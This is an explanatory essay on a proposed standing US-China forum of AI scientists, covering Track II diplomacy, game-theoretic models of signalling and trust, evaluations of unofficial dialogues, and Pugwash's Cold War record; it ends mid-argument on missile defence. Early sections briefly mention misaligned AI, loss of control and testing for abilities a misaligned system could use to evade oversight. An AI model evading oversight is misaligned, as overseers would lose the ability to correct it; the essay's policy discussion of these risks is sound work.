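# A Standing US-China Scientist Forum on AI Risk: Design, Precedents and Limits

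## What is a standing scientist forum, and what is it supposed to change?

A standing scientist forum on AI risk is a proposed channel through which academic AI researchers from the United States and China would meet, outside government, to discuss where the technology is heading and what could go wrong with it. "Standing" means that the forum has a fixed schedule, a core of returning members, and a permanent secretariat that works between meetings. Supporters hope that the members can correct mistaken beliefs each country holds about the other, and that the corrections will eventually reach decision-makers.

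*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) comes closest to a blueprint. It describes meetings about catastrophic risks from misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Participants come from American and Chinese institutions at least, none of them officially represents a government, and most have a technical background in AI. A company engineer would qualify under those rules, so a forum of academics is narrower. Its drawback is that academics do not run the frontier labs, the companies and institutes that build the most capable models. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, gives a reason for accepting that drawback. He argues that only disinterested scientists who know the technology from the inside have the moral weight to counter the people who are scaling it up for profit or national purposes.

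Members would exchange forecasts, such as when they expect AI systems to do most AI research without human help. They would also compare safety findings. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Topics for Track IIs* suggests methods for detecting hazardous behavior and tests for abilities that would help a misaligned system evade oversight. The most delicate topic would be what each side fears about the other's conduct. American officials accuse Chinese companies of distillation, which means copying a rival's model by training on its outputs. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests that the Chinese Communist Party probably sees the greatest danger in an American lab rushing out a model under pressure from competitors and investors. The scientists cannot settle either complaint, but they may be able to tell whether a fear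 is sincere and whether it rests on a technical mistake.

In late April 2026, three American researchers and policy specialists went to China to discuss loss of control over AI. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) reports that they found a basis for structured dialogue. A single trip can establish that, but it cannot show whether the forecasts people offered were honest. A group that reconvenes a year later can look back at those forecasts. Repeated meetings also help because progress is uneven. Ryan Hass, who has spent seven years in a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that some rounds seem to achieve nothing and others bring a sudden step forward.

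### Tracks and other terms

Diplomats sort talks by who attends. Track I means official talks between governments, such as the dialogue that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026. The two governments use different names for it. ChinaTechNews reported in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) that the White House text has "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one has "AI".

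Track 1.5 dialogues mix non-government experts with officials who attend in a private capacity. In the Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue, for example, which the University of California started in 1993, academics meet with foreign and defense ministry officials.

A standing scientist forum would be a Track II dialogue whose members are scientists. Track II participants don't represent governments, though they may have close contacts in them. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of one such series of dialogues, whose eighth round brought former officials, scholars and industry experts to Beijing in October 2025.

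That agreement is also a kind of readout, a short public account of a closed meeting that the participants agree on. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2023) is another, from the first meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series for senior Chinese and Western scientists. Meetings that issue readouts usually also have a rule that participants may use what they heard but may not reveal who said it.

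An epistemic community is a network of experts in several countries who share standards of evidence and advise their own governments. The usual example is the arms control specialists of the Cold War. Transfer happens when participants in an unofficial dialogue pass ideas to people who can act on them. Yaqi Li gives the example of Jade Leung in *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student prize essay from China Focus. Leung moved from an Oxford research center to the British government's AI Safety Institute and took with her concepts and contacts from cross-border research.

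### The claim as a chain

The case for the forum is a chain of four links, each of which depends on the one before:

1. **Learning.** Researchers find out something true about the other side.
2. **Trust.** They come to trust one another.
3. **Transfer.** They carry what they have learned home.
4. **Action.** Officials or frontier labs do something differently as a result.

A chain like this is less likely to hold than it looks. If each of the four links has a 0.7 probability of holding, given that the earlier ones have held, the probability that the whole chain holds is about 0.24. If each link's probability is 0.5, the total falls to about 0.06. These numbers are only illustrative, and meetings cost little enough that a forum may be worthwhile even if its chance of success is low. But participants can be delighted with a forum that has no effect beyond its meetings.

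Learning is probably the easiest link to believe in. R. David Edelman, Hass's colleague in the dialogue with Tsinghua, told Brookings how significant it was to hear from Beijing that the technology was moving faster than the Chinese government could keep up with. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) reports that former American officials also value AI safety talks for what they reveal about China's advances and vulnerabilities, though they were speaking of official talks. It is harder to tell a true statement from a convenient one. The record of US-China AI dialogues since 2019 and experience with exchanging forecasts both bear on this link.

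Edelman says the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue has relied on mutual interest, although the two governments do not trust each other on these issues. The proposal asks only for trust between individuals, which affects how much weight a researcher gives to what a counterpart tells her. Guest and colleagues warn that this trust may break when a participant's own institution acts against the views he expressed, unless the others already understood how little influence he had there. The main evidence on this kind of trust comes from studies of repeated contact between rivals and from the talks that American and Chinese scientists have held on nuclear weapons.

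Transfer looks weakest on the American side. Li argues that the Americans who attend Track II meetings and the specialists who brief Congress on AI work in largely separate professional worlds. He gives the example of a glossary of AI terms that the Brookings-Tsinghua group published in 2024, which no mechanism feeds into the work of the US standards agency. Chinese participants are closer to their government. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) names among the key figures in Chinese AI safety policy Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, the country's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Fu has helped lead Track II talks with Americans, and Yao helped convene the first IDAIS meeting. But closeness to the state also limits what Chinese participants can say and makes Western colleagues wonder whose opinion they are hearing. Chinese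 scientists may therefore speak less freely than American ones, even though their ideas reach government more easily. The best test of transfer is the history of the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both Cold War blocs discussed nuclear weapons. The objection that influence would stay within universities is also about transfer.

Guest and colleagues propose that a forum could lead to action by changing what each country expects of the other. Each country may hold back from safety measures because it believes the other would not reciprocate. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expressed this belief in September 2026, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The belief becomes harder to hold if scientists from both countries publicly declare the same worry. This works only if both sides would prefer mutual caution. If a government intends to race whatever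 its rival does, accurate information about the rival's fears won't help and might even encourage it.

People who have negotiated with China expect little from official talks on AI. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six people from Track II and AI safety work to rate twelve possible topics for such talks. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue, while the other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. The sample is small and came mostly from Kimmel's own contacts, but the gap is at the point where a scientist forum would have to pass its ideas to officials. The evidence to examine on how well that handover works is Pugwash's record and the new official talks.

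### How it differs from other channels

Unlike negotiators, who follow instructions and trade concessions, members of a forum have nothing to trade. Guest and colleagues want "collaborative truth-seeking", in which participants work on a problem together instead of reciting positions. A member can concede a technical point without committing anyone. Governments can then take up an idea or disown it, which Edelman counts among the chief merits of Track II.

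A crisis hotline carries urgent messages between officials. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to create one for AI incidents. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) discusses a model often cited for it, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which grew out of a 1987 US-Soviet agreement and operates around the clock. A hotline still depends on someone answering. Kimmel recalls that during the 2023 spy balloon incident, the Chinese military did not connect a call from the US defense secretary. A scientist forum is far too slow for an emergency, but its members could work out beforehand what should count as one. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren) proposes something between the two, a standing dialogue for officials, with regular meetings and a narrow scope.

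Joint research is already common. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, including on AI safety. A forum would still add something, because co-authors share methods on one narrow question and publish the answer, while forum members would compare judgments, including judgments about each other's governments. Members would also have reason to avoid technical detail that could help someone build a more powerful system.

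A forum is harder to distinguish from a global scientific assessment, because the same people may do both. An assessment gathers experts from many countries to review the evidence and publish what it supports. The main example is the International AI Safety Report. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, has also signed IDAIS statements, as the list of participants in *International Dialogues on AI Safety* shows. In *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) propose an assessment body inspired by the IPCC, the UN-backed climate panel. They argue that it should have global membership, independent funding, no power to regulate, and as little entanglement with politics as possible. It would begin with fact-finding alone and would estimate when AI will reach various milestones. The United Nations has since set up its own scientific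 panel on AI.

An assessment and a forum therefore overlap on forecasts, but an assessment is meant to produce a statement that everyone can sign, while a forum would be more useful for finding out where Chinese and American researchers disagree and why. Its members can also discuss matters that an assessment has good reason to avoid, such as whether one country's labs believe the other's safety promises. But a forum lacks an assessment's authority, because outsiders can check a published report against its references but must rely largely on participants' accounts of a private conversation. The assessment can also supply the forum's agenda. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua suggests that US-China talks borrow the report's division of risks into misuse, malfunction and systemic effects.

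### Why these two countries

The Center for American Progress calls the United States and China the world's two leading AI powers, and the disputes of 2026 fit that description. Washington used export controls to take two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, off the market for weeks, and it got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and White House officials then publicly accused Chinese companies of distillation. The forum focuses on these two countries partly because they lead in AI and partly because, as Guest and colleagues argue, their relations are so strained that cooperation on safety is unlikely to arise by itself. Guest and colleagues would still invite people from third countries, because participants are more likely to treat the talks as a contest when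 there are only two delegations.

### Who has called for it

The comparison with the atomic scientists dates back to at least August 2015, when Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* compared an open letter against autonomous weapons to the appeal Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell had issued sixty years earlier. The open letter called for a ban but did not propose a forum. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2017) came closer to that idea by asking what the research community could do about a race between countries. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue first met in October 2019, according to *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020), before *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) recommended Track 1.5 and Track II channels between the US and China.

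*AI's Pugwash Moment*, the best-known appeal, is further from the proposal than its title suggests. The title refers to the first Pugwash meeting, which 22 scientists from ten countries held in Nova Scotia in 1957. Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former director of policy planning at the US State Department, and Fadi Chehadé, who once ran the body that coordinates internet addresses, wrote the piece in 2023. They called for a new Pugwash movement on AI that would bring together scientists, technologists, philosophers, ethicists and humanitarians from every continent. Since scores of AI frameworks already existed, its main work would be to connect the people behind them and get agreed measures carried out. They would model regulation on the loose group of organizations that runs the internet. They list "managing geopolitical risks", the job a private US-China channel would address, among four jobs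 for international institutions, but sketch arrangements only for the other three.

Later proposals have moved toward such a forum. In *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, Xu and Sun (2024) complained that foreign policy and military professionals dominated the existing Track II talks on AI. They asked for more scientists, who they thought would focus the talks on technical problems and make them less political. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) presents Pugwash as an example for AI researchers. In July 2026, Pugwash helped organize a meeting of Nobel laureates and others on AI and nuclear war. The resulting *Rome Declaration*, published by British Pugwash, calls for more research and dialogue on how to govern AI internationally.

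In September 2026 the Center for American Progress urged the two governments to set up a regular working group with officials, scientists, companies and safety organizations. This would be a more official body than a scientist forum. If the governments would not engage, the Center advised other countries, companies and civil society to keep the conversation going until they would, and said they could learn how from scientists and the climate movement.

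## Can repeated meetings create trust between rival states?

People who meet year after year often come to trust one another, but this doesn't mean their governments will, partly because "trust" can mean several things. Personal trust is a researcher's confidence that a particular colleague is telling her what he believes. Trust between states, as the political scientist Andrew Kydd defines it, is one side's belief that the other would rather cooperate than exploit its cooperation. Mutual interest is weaker than either kind of trust, since two governments may both want something from talks while each assumes the worst about the other.

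Wheeler (2008) objects that Kydd's definition leaves out what makes trust valuable. Following the philosopher Martin Hollis, he argues that real trust requires people who will not exploit someone even when they would gain by it. Two scientists may well develop that kind of trust, but the case for a forum only requires governments to trust each other in Kydd's sense.

Edelman has said that the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue relies on mutual interest rather than either kind of trust. In July 2026, Hass told Brookings that official talks would probably advance where both sides see a shared vulnerability. Edelman's main example is the fear that terrorists or criminals will use AI for biological or cyber attacks. Mutual interest is enough in that case, because each country gains from keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists whatever the other does. Slowing AI development is different, because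 a country that slows down alone may end up worse off.

### A game of caution and racing

Game theorists call this second kind of problem an assurance game, or a stag hunt. Suppose each country either develops AI cautiously or races. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the country choosing the row, and the second is its rival's.

| | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Be cautious** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
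| **Race** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both countries do best if both are cautious. But if one expects the other to race, it does better to race too, getting 2 instead of 0. Let *p* be the probability that the rival is cautious. Caution then yields 4*p* on average, and racing yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Caution is better only if 4*p* > 2 + *p*, that is, if *p* is above 2/3. An official who thinks the chances are even will therefore race, despite preferring mutual caution.

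Now suppose that the rival may be one of two types. A cautious type has the payoffs in the table and will hold back. A racing type would get more from racing against a cautious country than from mutual caution, so it races whatever it expects. An American scientist starts with a 50% belief that China is the cautious type, and at a meeting she hears a Chinese colleague say that his government wants to go slowly. If 90% of cautious types would produce such a statement, and 80% of racing types would too, Bayes' rule gives her new belief:

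(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53

This is cheap talk, a statement that is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. A costly signal is an act that would set back a party with hostile aims. Suppose the scientist instead sees China delay a powerful model and let foreign experts examine it, which 80% of cautious types would do but only 30% of racing types. Her estimate of the chance that China is cautious rises from 50% to 0.40/0.55, or about 73%, and she now favors caution.

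But she doesn't make policy. Suppose the official who sets it hears about the delay through a chain of briefings and summaries, and that half the time what reaches him is noise, equally likely to report a delay or no delay. The probability that he hears of a delay is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65 if China is cautious, and 0.40 if it is racing. His belief that China is cautious rises from 50% to only about 62%. He should still race, even though the scientist, who saw the evidence directly, is right to favor caution.

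The figures are invented, but they show whose decisions can change. The cheap statement changes someone's decision only if they already thought the other side was at least 64% likely to be cautious. The costly signal is enough for anyone who starts above about 43%, or above about 55% if the news arrives through the noisy channel. A forum is therefore most useful when officials are already near the threshold, and of very little use when they are sure the other side is racing.

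### When talk conveys information

A country that plans to race still claims to be cautious, because it gains if its rival believes it. In the table, a country that races gets 3 against a cautious rival and only 2 against another racer, so even a racing country wants its rival to hold back. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that a promise to cooperate conveys no information in games like this.

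Farrell and Rabin (1996) are less pessimistic in *Cheap Talk*. They give the example of a job applicant who would be miserable in a post that did not suit her abilities. She has no reason to lie about them, so the employer can believe her even though her claims take no effort to make. If she wants the better-paid post whatever her abilities, the employer can learn nothing from what she says. A listener should therefore ask why the speaker would want a claim to be believed.

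Most conversations between American and Chinese scientists would fall between those two cases. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that when interests partly overlap, a speaker can be believed if she is vague. Imagine a Chinese scientist who knows how many years her country is from a dangerous capability. Her American listener thinks any figure from zero to ten is equally likely. She would like him to believe the date is one year later than it is, to make China look a little less threatening. He can't trust an exact figure, because she would always add a year. But he can believe her if she says only "less than three years" or "more than three". He will then guess the middle of the range, 1.5 or 6.5 years. If the truth is two years, she would like him to think three, which is closer to 1.5 than to 6.5, so she tells the truth. The cutoff is three years because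 she would then like him to think four, which is equally far from both guesses. If she wanted to shift his belief by two and a half years or more, even this crude answer would stop being credible.

Participants should expect rough answers on sensitive subjects, and a more precise answer is not necessarily more honest. Scientists can be more exact when misleading the listener would also hurt the speaker. A researcher who has found that a safety test doesn't work has little to gain from letting the other country rely on it, unless she wants that country to fail.

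Laboratory evidence on promises is more encouraging than Aumann's argument. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) had students in Barcelona play three assurance games, one of which is the game in the table with every payoff multiplied by ten and raised by 50. Without messages, pairs reached the best outcome 21% of the time. When one player could first send a message announcing a choice, this rose to 84%. In a prisoner's dilemma, where a player gains by cheating even a partner who cooperates, 79% of senders promised to cooperate, but only about one in ten of those kept the promise. Messages also helped much less in an assurance game when senders had to choose their move before writing. A government that has committed to racing before its scientists meet is in a similar position.

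Two-way talk, which a forum offers, did worse in another experiment. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) let both players announce their choices in a game with a higher threshold for cooperation. Players promised to cooperate 81% of the time but did so only 42% of the time, compared with 19% when they could not send messages. All these students knew each other's payoffs, whereas Washington and Beijing are unsure of each other's.

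Theorists disagree about whether talk helps under that kind of doubt. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström (2011) model two leaders who do not know how aggressive the other is. A few types of leader would attack whatever the other did. Fear of them makes slightly milder leaders attack, which makes still milder ones attack, until everyone does. Talk can break this spiral if the leaders who would attack regardless are rare. Moderately tough leaders announce that they are hawks because they most want to know what the other will do. Those who claim to be doves are then mostly peaceable, so they can risk trusting each other.

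Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, reach a much more pessimistic result by assuming that the two countries are unsure about a fact that affects them both, such as whether military technology favors the attacker. Each has slightly different information about it. Country A may be sure that cooperation makes sense, and sure that country B agrees, but unsure whether B knows that A thinks so. That small doubt is enough to destroy cooperation, and in many cases talking does not restore it.

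Both kinds of doubt exist in AI. Americans may wonder whether Beijing would exploit their restraint, and both governments may wonder whether a six-month lead would be decisive. Private reassurance works better against the first doubt than the second. A joint public finding might do more about the second, since each government would know the other had read it.

### Costly signals and their limits

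Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argued that states can build trust with costly signals so long as trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. The first concession must be large enough that a hostile state would not make it, but small enough that a well-meaning state would. A hostile state would make a trivial concession in the hope of cheating later, when more is at stake. In later work, Kydd claimed that a suitable concession exists however little the two sides trust each other at the start.

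*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) tested this on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates. Each player had either cooperative or hostile payoffs, and knew only the odds that the other player was cooperative. Pairs played one round at varying stakes and then a second at fixed stakes. As Kydd predicted, a cooperative move was better evidence of a cooperative player when the stakes were higher. Cooperative players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. Pairs of cooperative players did best at middling stakes. But initial distrust mattered much more than Kydd expected. When players started with only a one-in-three chance of facing a cooperative partner, pairs who both wanted to cooperate still failed to do so 60–80% of the time, even at middling stakes.

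Even giving up a class of weapons may not reassure a rival. The United States renounced biological weapons under President Nixon and signed the treaty banning them, but Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* recounts that Soviet decision-makers apparently suspected a trick to disarm them. Ken Alibek, who later defected, recalled that they took defensive research at Fort Detrick as a sign of a hidden offensive program, and the Soviet program grew into the largest ever. Founders Pledge suggests that more contact between experts might have prevented this. That may be true, but meetings will not easily reassure people who treat missing evidence as proof of concealment.

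Good signals of a country's intentions are harder to find in AI. Founders Pledge points out that training a model on human feedback, a standard safety method, also makes the model more useful. A country racing to build AI would therefore fund that kind of safety work too, so the spending is weak evidence of its intentions. Delaying a release or admitting outside inspectors would be stronger evidence, but academics can do neither on behalf of a government or a frontier lab. They can help each side design such signals and recognize the other's.

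### What repetition adds

Repeating the same statement every year adds almost nothing to trust. In the Bayesian example, six independent statements that are easy to make would barely raise a 50% belief above the threshold. But six statements from the same delegation are not independent, because a racing government that lied the first time has good reason to keep lying.

Repeated meetings help when they produce new information. Aumann and Hart (2003), in *Long Cheap Talk*, proved that a long conversation can achieve more than a single message, even when only one side has private information. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum between talk that is impossible to verify and talk that is impossible to fake, the two cases economists often assume. A standing forum can make some statements easier to verify. If a Chinese member says that a national lab will publish its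 safety tests by June, her colleagues can check in July, and her reputation will suffer if she was bluffing. In experiments, *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* found that seeing a partner's past behavior worked better than hearing promises in games where promises should not be credible.

A good record on small matters is limited evidence of trustworthiness for two reasons. First, a patient deceiver would build the same record. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* identifies a related tension for governments between getting cooperation now and building trust for later, because a rival that expects reciprocity has reason to behave well whatever its intentions. Second, ten years of honest answers are good evidence that a scientist reports what she believes, but she may not know what her government is planning.

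### Seven ways a dialogue might work

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, has funded several Track II dialogues, including the Brookings-Tsinghua one. In its paper, the charity criticizes advocates for talking about "building trust" without explaining how that changes what states do, and offers seven explanations. Founders Pledge is not a neutral judge of work it funds, but it says the paper only partly validates these explanations.

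The first explanation is that meetings let the two sides exchange information. Founders Pledge says that trust affects both what a listener already believes and how much new information changes her mind. But participants can learn without trusting anyone, for example by noticing whether the other delegation defers to its safety researchers or ignores them. They may also learn that the other side is hostile, which is useful to know. This explanation best fits a forum of academics, but a delegation that exaggerates its country's abilities can make the race worse, and claims about software are hard to check.

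Another explanation is that experts solve problems that diplomats lack the time or technical knowledge to solve. Founders Pledge calls this a "diplomatic subsidy", by analogy with a theory that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them. Scientists are well suited to this work, which requires little trust. But such help is useful only to governments that already want an agreement.

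Three more explanations depend on the participants' careers and contacts. Dialogues may train people who later enter government, which is plausible where few people understand both AI and China, but slow and impossible to schedule. They may support official talks by floating ideas first, but only if officials know the forum exists and want to use it. They can also carry messages in a crisis. A former US policymaker told Founders Pledge that in 2020, when some in the Chinese military feared an American attack, China raised the fear through unofficial dialogues. The message reached the Pentagon, whose leaders called their counterparts to deny any such plan. The example is impressive, but it rests largely on one unnamed person's account, and the institutions involved could reach the Pentagon in a way that a group of computer scientists might not.

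Unofficial dialogues can also keep work going when a new administration loses interest in official talks. A permanent secretariat and a fixed schedule help with this, unless the administration obstructs unofficial contacts too. Founders Pledge recommends including right-leaning Americans to make obstruction less likely.

According to the explanation Founders Pledge considers strongest, dialogues bring neglected dangers to the attention of powerful people in several countries at once. It says a session usually costs $100,000 to $300,000. It also argues that in a centralized state like China, top leaders who are persuaded of an idea can push it through a resistant bureaucracy. The case for drawing leaders' attention to AI is somewhat weaker now that the subject is on both presidents' agendas. A forum could still draw attention to particular dangers, such as loss of control, that leaders might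 otherwise neglect in favor of trade and chips.

Most of these explanations hold only if the dialogue has some connection to people in power. Founders Pledge says that even for exchanging information, organizers and participants must be able to reach decision-makers through briefings, written readouts or personal contacts. It advises against funding any dialogue with no link to policymaking, and suggests that an ordinary scientific conference may be more appropriate if the only aim is to solve technical problems.

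### What evaluations have measured

Researchers have mostly measured effects on participants, because those are what they can observe. Many dialogue organizers appeal to contact theory, the idea that meeting members of another group reduces prejudice. Founders Pledge cites a 2006 meta-analysis that found a modest average correlation of −0.215 between contact and prejudice. Founders Pledge declines to rely on this research because prejudice may not be what divides two states, and nobody knows how changing a few people's minds would affect national policy.

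The National Research Council's *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000) identified the same gap in workshops that bring together people from opposing sides of a conflict. Organizers had goals for the workshops and hopes for the conflict, but no well-developed theory connecting the two, and the long-term effects might be impossible to measure directly. *Rethinking the role of track two diplomacy in conflict resolution* (2021), a study of a program for Turkish and Kurdish participants, illustrates the problem. Interviews showed that participants had adopted lessons from peace processes elsewhere, but the peace process they were meant to help ended in 2015.

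Other evaluations trace whether ideas from unofficial dialogues reach official negotiations. Cuhadar (2009), in *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy*, compared four Israeli-Palestinian initiatives, on water and on Jerusalem, to see what each contributed to negotiations and policy. Inclusive Peace's *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking* (2023) examined the wars in Yemen and Syria and reported both successful transfers and a long list of obstacles. Such tracing can show that an idea passed from a dialogue into negotiations, but it is much weaker evidence that the idea would not have got there anyway.

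The political scientist Tobias Böhmelt made one of the few attempts to measure the effect of unofficial talks, using attempts to mediate conflicts. According to Founders Pledge, he found that official mediation generally did better than unofficial mediation, and that combining them was about 1.2 times as effective as official mediation alone. But organizers may choose conflicts that are easier to solve, and governments that badly want peace may welcome every kind of help. Either would make unofficial talks look useful even if they had no effect. An AI forum's success would also be harder to observe than a mediator's, because mediators can see whether the fighting stops, while a forum might only make an AI race slightly less reckless than it would have been.

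Even a well-documented case does not show what would have happened without the meetings. Henry Kissinger attended Pugwash meetings in the 1960s, and in 1967 a Czech participant surprised him by saying that Moscow feared a rapprochement between the United States and China. Two years later Kissinger was national security adviser, and he went on to help bring about that rapprochement. Founders Pledge cites this as an example of what unofficial contacts can do, but concedes that Kissinger, or anyone in his job, might have seen the opportunity without them.

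An AI forum could make it a little easier to tell whether its meetings build trust by asking officials what they believe about the other country before and after each briefing. If their beliefs never changed, the forum could conclude that the meetings had not built trust. If they did change, the forum would still have to find out whether anyone acted differently, and with only two governments it would have no comparison group.

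## What did American and Soviet scientists achieve by meeting?

American and Soviet scientists began meeting in 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons and were still meeting when the Cold War ended. Their talks are the best test so far of whether a forum of scientists can change what rival governments do. There is good evidence that the talks changed some scientists' minds, but much weaker evidence that governments then acted differently. The scientists may well have helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses.

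### How the Pugwash conferences worked

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read a statement in London that Albert Einstein and other scientists had signed. It warned of the danger of hydrogen bombs and called on scientists to hold a conference. Soviet scientists could not have come a few years earlier. Rotblat (2001), a physicist who helped organize the conference and later ran the series of meetings that followed, recalls that Soviet and Western scientists had hardly any relations under Stalin, who died in 1953.

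The organizers planned to meet in New Delhi, but the Suez crisis of 1956 made travel too uncertain. Sachse (2020), in *Patronage Impossible*, recounts that two rich men had offered to pay if they could choose the place. The shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis wanted Monte Carlo, and the industrialist Cyrus Eaton wanted his lodge in Pugwash, the Canadian village where he was born. The organizers eventually took Eaton's offer, and 22 scientists met there in July 1957, four of them from the Soviet Union. (The usual count of 22 leaves out Eric Burhop, a left-wing physicist whose presence the organizers wanted to play down, and includes a Harvard law professor.)

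A five-member Continuing Committee ran the series. *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) describes how it worked. The committee chose whom to invite, often on a personal recommendation, and attending one year did not guarantee an invitation the next. Participants read each other's papers beforehand, talked for three to five days, and agreed not to reveal who had said what. The committee also set aside small rooms for unplanned conversations. Everyone attended in a private capacity or, as Rotblat put it in 1962, "representing nobody but ourselves".

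In December 1957 the committee agreed that its aims were to influence governments, connect scientists and educate the public. For its private meetings it wanted scientists who were "influential with their governments". Leo Szilard, who had worked on the American atomic bomb, wrote in *The First Pugwash*, after the first conference, about informal talks in which a man could respond with a frown or a smile and say nothing. A guarded delegate could therefore show a reaction without putting a position on record.

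Eaton's office also supplied a secretariat, whose staff processed nearly 1,000 pages of material at the second conference. The organizers did without it at a 1959 meeting in Baden, Austria, which Rotblat considered less effective than earlier ones, "probably because of the lack of proper organization". The participants had also quarreled over stalled test-ban negotiations, which may have made the meeting less effective too. The comparison is still some of the only evidence on what a secretariat contributes.

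About 430 scientists had attended at least one Pugwash conference by 1967, and Pugwash had held more than 275 conferences, symposia and workshops by 2002, according to *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, a profile on the Nobel Prize website.

### Sealed boxes and the test ban

By 1962 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had spent four years negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect an underground explosion, but scientists could not always distinguish it from an earthquake. The Western governments therefore wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites, but Soviet leaders feared the inspectors would spy.

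At a Pugwash conference that September, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed a large network of automatic seismic stations. According to the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter, each station would record tremors on sealed instruments, or "black boxes", and an international authority would periodically collect and analyze the records. American negotiators had already suggested using unmanned stations to supplement staffed posts and inspections, but now Soviet scientists had put their names to a plan as well.

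Governments took up the idea within weeks. In November 1962 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Parliament that the boxes might reduce the number of unexplained tremors but would not remove the need for verification (Hansard, 1962). By mid-December the Soviet Union had offered to put three boxes on its territory and let international staff visit them. A British minister replied that some on-site inspection would still be necessary (Hansard, December 1962).

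In January 1963 the Soviet Union also accepted three inspections a year, an offer it had made before and then dropped. The United States had wanted at least ten. It lowered its demand to eight, with black boxes included, and then to seven, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* and a second article, *Scientists at Harvard Back JFK's Policy*. Neither side would move further. In August the three governments signed a treaty that needed neither inspectors nor black boxes. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground.

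The scientists had agreed on the boxes, but their governments disagreed about what they were for. The Federation of American Scientists reported in early 1963 that Moscow favored them as a way to resolve the dispute over inspections, while Washington saw them only as an addition to inspections and national detection systems. A joint technical proposal could not settle how much risk of cheating each government would accept.

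Some historians nevertheless give Pugwash credit for the treaty. Kai-Henrik Barth, whose work Kraft and Sachse summarize, argues that the conferences generated ideas that shaped it. The Pugwash Newsletter (1964) also claimed influence. It asserted that there was "little doubt" Pugwash discussions had inspired a Soviet disarmament proposal of 1962, and pointed to the close match between ideas discussed at Pugwash and at the official talks in Geneva. But scientists who were following the Geneva talks would have discussed the same ideas even if they had no influence on the diplomats.

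The National Security Archive, which published 65 declassified American records of the negotiations, concludes that other causes drove the US position: world opinion, pressure from allies, the Soviet weapons program and fear of more countries getting the bomb. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, provided another unofficial channel, carrying messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev from October 1962 until the treaty was signed.

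The black boxes are therefore a better example of transfer than of action. The idea went from a conference to an official Soviet offer in about three months. It may have moved that fast because Soviet officials had approved it beforehand and used the conference to try it out. If so, Pugwash was a useful place to float a proposal, but the offer would not mean that the scientists had persuaded anyone.

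### Missile defense and the 1972 treaty

The discussions of missile defense are a better test, because American scientists had to change Soviet minds. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) shoots down incoming nuclear missiles. By the early 1960s, many American scientists had concluded that such defenses would speed up the arms race and make a crisis more dangerous.

Suppose, for example, that each country has 1,000 missiles and a surprise attack would destroy 80% of them. The victim could still fire back 200, which should be enough to deter an attack. But if the attacker had a shield that could stop 200 missiles, it could strike first and suffer no retaliation, so both countries would have a reason to fire early in a crisis. To get 200 missiles through the shield after being attacked, the victim would need 400 to survive, so it would have to double its arsenal to 2,000 in response to a purely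 defensive weapon.

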